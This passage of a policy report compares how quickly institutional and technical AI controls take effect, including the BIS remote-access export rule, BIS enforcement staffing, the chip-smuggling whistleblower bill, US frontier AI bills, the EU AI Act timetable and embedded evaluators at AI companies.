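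"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the working rate assumed earlier, that many chips would take a little over a year to reach the EU's training threshold of 10^25 operations.

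The rule adds up computing power at a single data centre or across centres that operate as a linked system. A Chinese company might therefore stay below the limit by renting 500 chips from each of several unrelated operators. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. Some companies will probably be tempted to describe other work as recommender systems.

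The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

### Why it could take effect in three days

BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments on it. As Johnson explains, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 let the department skip the usual notice and comment period. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule began to apply to them.

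The preparation took much longer. BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position made little difference to AI until October 2022, when the United States began restricting chip sales to China. The remote-access loophole then stayed open for four years, although BIS narrowed it for some buyers. One licensing policy in the Federal Register required approved recipients in China to screen their remote users.

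Congress had also tried to close the loophole. Republican congressman Michael Lawler introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House passed it. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* noted that the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. BIS acted first, under its existing powers.

The final push for the rule came from a scandal over Megaspeed, the cloud company under investigation for possible smuggling. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the dispute. In the week before the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict NVIDIA's exports to the company. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026),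 states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggests that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics.

### Rules that BIS adopted and then dropped

Fast adoption did not help two earlier BIS rules. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and the first controls on the weights of some closed models. Companies generally had until May 15 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of it.

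The second rule, published on September 30, 2025, extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. It applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year, starting November 10 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

Both rules would count as successes for the institutional approach if we measured it by adoptions, although neither had much chance to change anything. Governments can also reverse a device mandate, as Congress did with the seat-belt interlock, but suspending a licence requirement may be easier because nobody has to remove anything from a product.

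### Who can enforce the remote-access rule

BIS can fine an American exporter, but it has much less power over a data centre in Johor that rents chips to a Chinese company through an intermediary. The rule therefore leaves much of the work to exporters, chip factories and data centres. These companies have to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, which a shell company can hide for years.

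The rule also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive, so a check at the time of sale is not enough. Data centres that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that wants NVIDIA's next generation of chips, but it would matter less to a smuggler who planned to close the business after one large order.

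BIS can also put pressure on governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. It also needs governments' help, because American agents can't inspect a foreign data centre on their own. Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and its agents checked the company's sites with Singapore's police in June 2025.

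A location check would do little to enforce this rule, because it doesn't show who uses the chips. An identity check by the cloud company is more relevant, and the rule effectively requires one. The institution therefore creates demand for a control that the company may build into its service.

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS's enforcement unit is small for this job. *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee by BIS head Kessler (2026), gives the current figures and the administration's request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The earlier figures below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), except those for overseas officers, which come from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

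| Enforcement capacity | Earlier | July 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 247 (fiscal 2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Budget | $86 million (fiscal 2024) | $122 million | $301 million |
| Officials overseas | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

The unit's number of positions grew by about a fifth in two years. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter would have increased about sixfold over the same time. The number of sites to inspect will have grown more slowly, since data centres have also become larger, but inspectors have probably not kept up. They also have to cover aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else on the export-control list.

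In 2025 each agent had an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, which BIS said was far more than agents at comparable agencies handle. Kessler thinks the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Outside researchers agree that there is a shortage, though Kessler, as an official asking for money, has a reason to stress it. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) calculated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double BIS's annual enforcement budget.

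The number of people BIS needs is much less clear. *Export Controls* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term workforce plan. BIS last made a bureau-wide plan in 2016. The Commerce Department agreed that a new one was needed, then told GAO in December 2025 that it would not respond further.

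BIS's budget also depends on politics. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million in emergency funds, more than 10% of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. A few months later the administration requested the largest increase in BIS's history, to $303 million for fiscal 2026. Congress gave it about $235 million. A House bill would provide $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill 32 to 28, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026), but the bill also covers many other agencies, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support BIS has.

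Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress new agents would pay for themselves through fines. On average they do. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* cites an enforcement budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025 and $192 million in penalties. But a few very large cases, such as a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials, can dominate such totals. The next 100 agents might not find another case like it, but they could still be worth hiring if they deterred smugglers.

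Kessler testified that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, while the enforcement budget barely changed. Some of the increase must come from investigations that began years earlier, but it suggests that enforcement depends on the willingness to punish companies as well as the number of investigators.

### Would tracking devices relieve the shortage?

A tracking system could save inspectors' time or use more of it. Suppose a location system produced a hypothetical 20 alerts a week that BIS couldn't resolve by email or telephone, or 1,040 a year. Each of 25 overseas officials would have about 42 a year to handle, nearly one a week on top of their existing work. With 65 officials, each would have 16 a year.

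The system would save BIS the most time by clearing sites that need no visit. It would save the least if BIS had to investigate every failed reply, so the threshold for opening an investigation matters about as much as the accuracy of the pings.

Alerts that nobody follows up could do some harm. A smuggler who saw BIS ignore several missing chips would learn that defying the system was safe, whereas without tracking the smuggler could only guess. The case for chip tracking is stronger if Congress also funds some of the requested staff. CNAS recommended both location checks and a larger BIS budget, which seems right.

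### Paying people to report smuggling

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has the same aim as chip tracking but relies on informants. BIS would have to set up a secure website for reports and keep informants' names confidential. Employers could not fire or otherwise punish informants. Anyone whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). A credible report would have to lead to a formal investigation within 60 days.

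The bill copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC has paid informants over $2.2 billion since 2011. Because each award is 10% to 30% of the penalty, CNAS infers total penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. This shows that rewards can produce valuable tips, though the SEC might have discovered some of those cases anyway.

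Unlike a ping, an informant can provide evidence of who ordered the chips, who the real customer is and which manager knew. In March 2026 prosecutors announced charges against three people over an alleged plot in 2023 to send controlled chips to China through Thailand. The order was for 750 servers worth about $170 million. A large reward might have led someone at the supplier or the Thai company to expose such a scheme sooner.

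The rewards would work better against large companies than against small smuggling rings. A 10% to 30% share of a fine the size of Applied Materials' would be $25 million to $76 million. But a shell company with no assets pays no fine, so an employee who exposed it might receive nothing. An American ban on retaliation would also be hard to enforce for a warehouse worker in Bangkok.

Informants would add to BIS's workload, just as devices would. The 60-day requirement would stop officials from leaving credible reports unread, but with its current staff, BIS might have less time for existing cases.

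This bill is probably the closest counterpart in Congress to chip tracking. Senators introduced it in April 2025, a month before the tracking bill appeared in the House. The Senate passed it 13 months later, on May 20, 2026, by unanimous consent (no senator objected). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its own version on April 22, about four weeks after approving the tracking bill.

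The whistleblower bill did better than the tracking bill in the Senate and slightly worse in the House committee. It was easier to support because it requires almost nothing of companies that obey the law, while tracking would affect every exporter of advanced chips. Its success is evidence that Congress doesn't resist institutional measures in general, but it doesn't show that Congress would accept a demanding one as readily.

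### Three bills on frontier AI

The more demanding institutional proposals have made less progress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals to regulate the most capable AI models. None had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

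Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

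Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. A new regulator would need most of that time to hire people who understand the models, and it would compete for them with the companies it regulated.

These bills have no close technical equivalent, because a chip can count operations but no device can decide whether a model is safe enough to release. That is a harder task than tracking chips, so it would be unfair to conclude from the bills' slow progress that institutions spread slowly.

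### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in adopting a broad AI law, and its timetable shows how long this can take. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Article 113 of the Act then phases in its duties:

- Bans on a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, applied from February 2025.
- Duties on developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission's power to fine those developers followed a year later.
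- Duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. AI in regulated products such as medical devices had another year.

In November 2025 the Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed postponing the high-risk duties to as late as December 2027, and those for regulated products to August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. On that schedule, the main high-risk duties would begin more than six and a half years after the Commission first proposed them.

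The rules for general-purpose models took effect before the high-risk rules, even though negotiators added them after the 2021 proposal. They apply to relatively few developers, while the high-risk rules affect many employers, banks, schools and software companies. Weinberg's point about the number of decisions apparently also applies to institutional rules that cover only a few companies.

The delay also shows that institutional rules can depend on unfinished engineering. An inspector can't check whether hiring software is accurate enough until somebody has decided how to measure its accuracy. Legislators imposed a duty before there was a way to meet it, which is much the same risk as requiring a chip feature before anyone has built it.

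### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Anthropic made the quickest institutional change of 2026 without legislation. On October 15, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

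OpenAI followed about a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and Transluce and Goodfire (which develop ways to study how models work). Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

Assessors like these can check built-in controls and investigate things that those controls don't report, such as whether managers overruled a safety team. Six people can't examine everything at a company the size of Anthropic, but they can choose where to look, and staff won't always know in advance what the assessors will ask for.

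Bank examiners have a legal right to be in the bank, but an AI company that volunteered for assessment could presumably let the agreement lapse. It may also be less likely to renew after a damaging report, and the assessors know this. The SAFE AI Act would remove that weakness by making the evaluators government staff.

METR works at both companies, which suggests that few organisations can do this job. If Congress required assessors at every leading developer, a shortage of qualified people might slow deployment more than the companies' resistance would.

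### Comparing the dates

The table separates the dates when these measures became public, became binding and began to operate. The last two rows cover the built-in controls on chips.

| Measure | First public | Adopted | In operation | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | January 2025 | BIS never enforced it | None |
| Remote-access rule | 2025, as a House bill | November 19, 2026 | Existing services have until February 17, 2027 | Too early to tell |
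| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | April 2025 | Senate passage only, May 2026 | Would follow enactment | None |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | By December 2026 | Not law | No | None |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Added to the 2021 proposal | 2024 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Not measured |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | April 2021 | 2024 | Due August 2026; the Commission proposed December 2027 | Not measured |
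| Assessors at Anthropic | October 2026 | October 2026 | Six METR staff | Not measured |
| Assessors at OpenAI | November 2026 | November 2026 | Four organisations | Not measured |
| Chip Security Act | May 2025 | Not law | No | None |
| Fleet Intelligence | December 2025 | Required of foreign neoclouds from November 2026 | Over 100,000 GPUs, many by choice | Not measured |

Neither kind of control has been clearly faster. Some institutional measures took a few days and others have taken years, and the same is true of the devices. The table lists no measured effects, so it can't show that the faster measures did more good.

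How long the remote-access rule and Fleet Intelligence took depends heavily on where one starts counting. The rule took three days from filing, over a year from the House bill, or four years from the first chip restrictions. Both could appear quickly because slower work had come first. A 2018 law had given BIS the power to act without notice, and NVIDIA had spent years developing the security functions that Fleet Intelligence uses.

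The measures also differ in scope and stringency. The EU's law covers many industries in 27 countries, while Anthropic's arrangement covers one company that agreed to it. A fair test would compare measures that place a similar burden on similar companies. Both technical and institutional measures spread quickly when voluntary and met delay when mandatory, so whether a measure is compulsory may explain more of the difference in speed than whether it is built into the technology.

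BIS's rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and NVIDIA announced its tracking requirement 11 days later. Both followed the Megaspeed scandal and affect foreign cloud companies. The scandal probably influenced their timing more than the fact that one is an institutional rule and the other a device.
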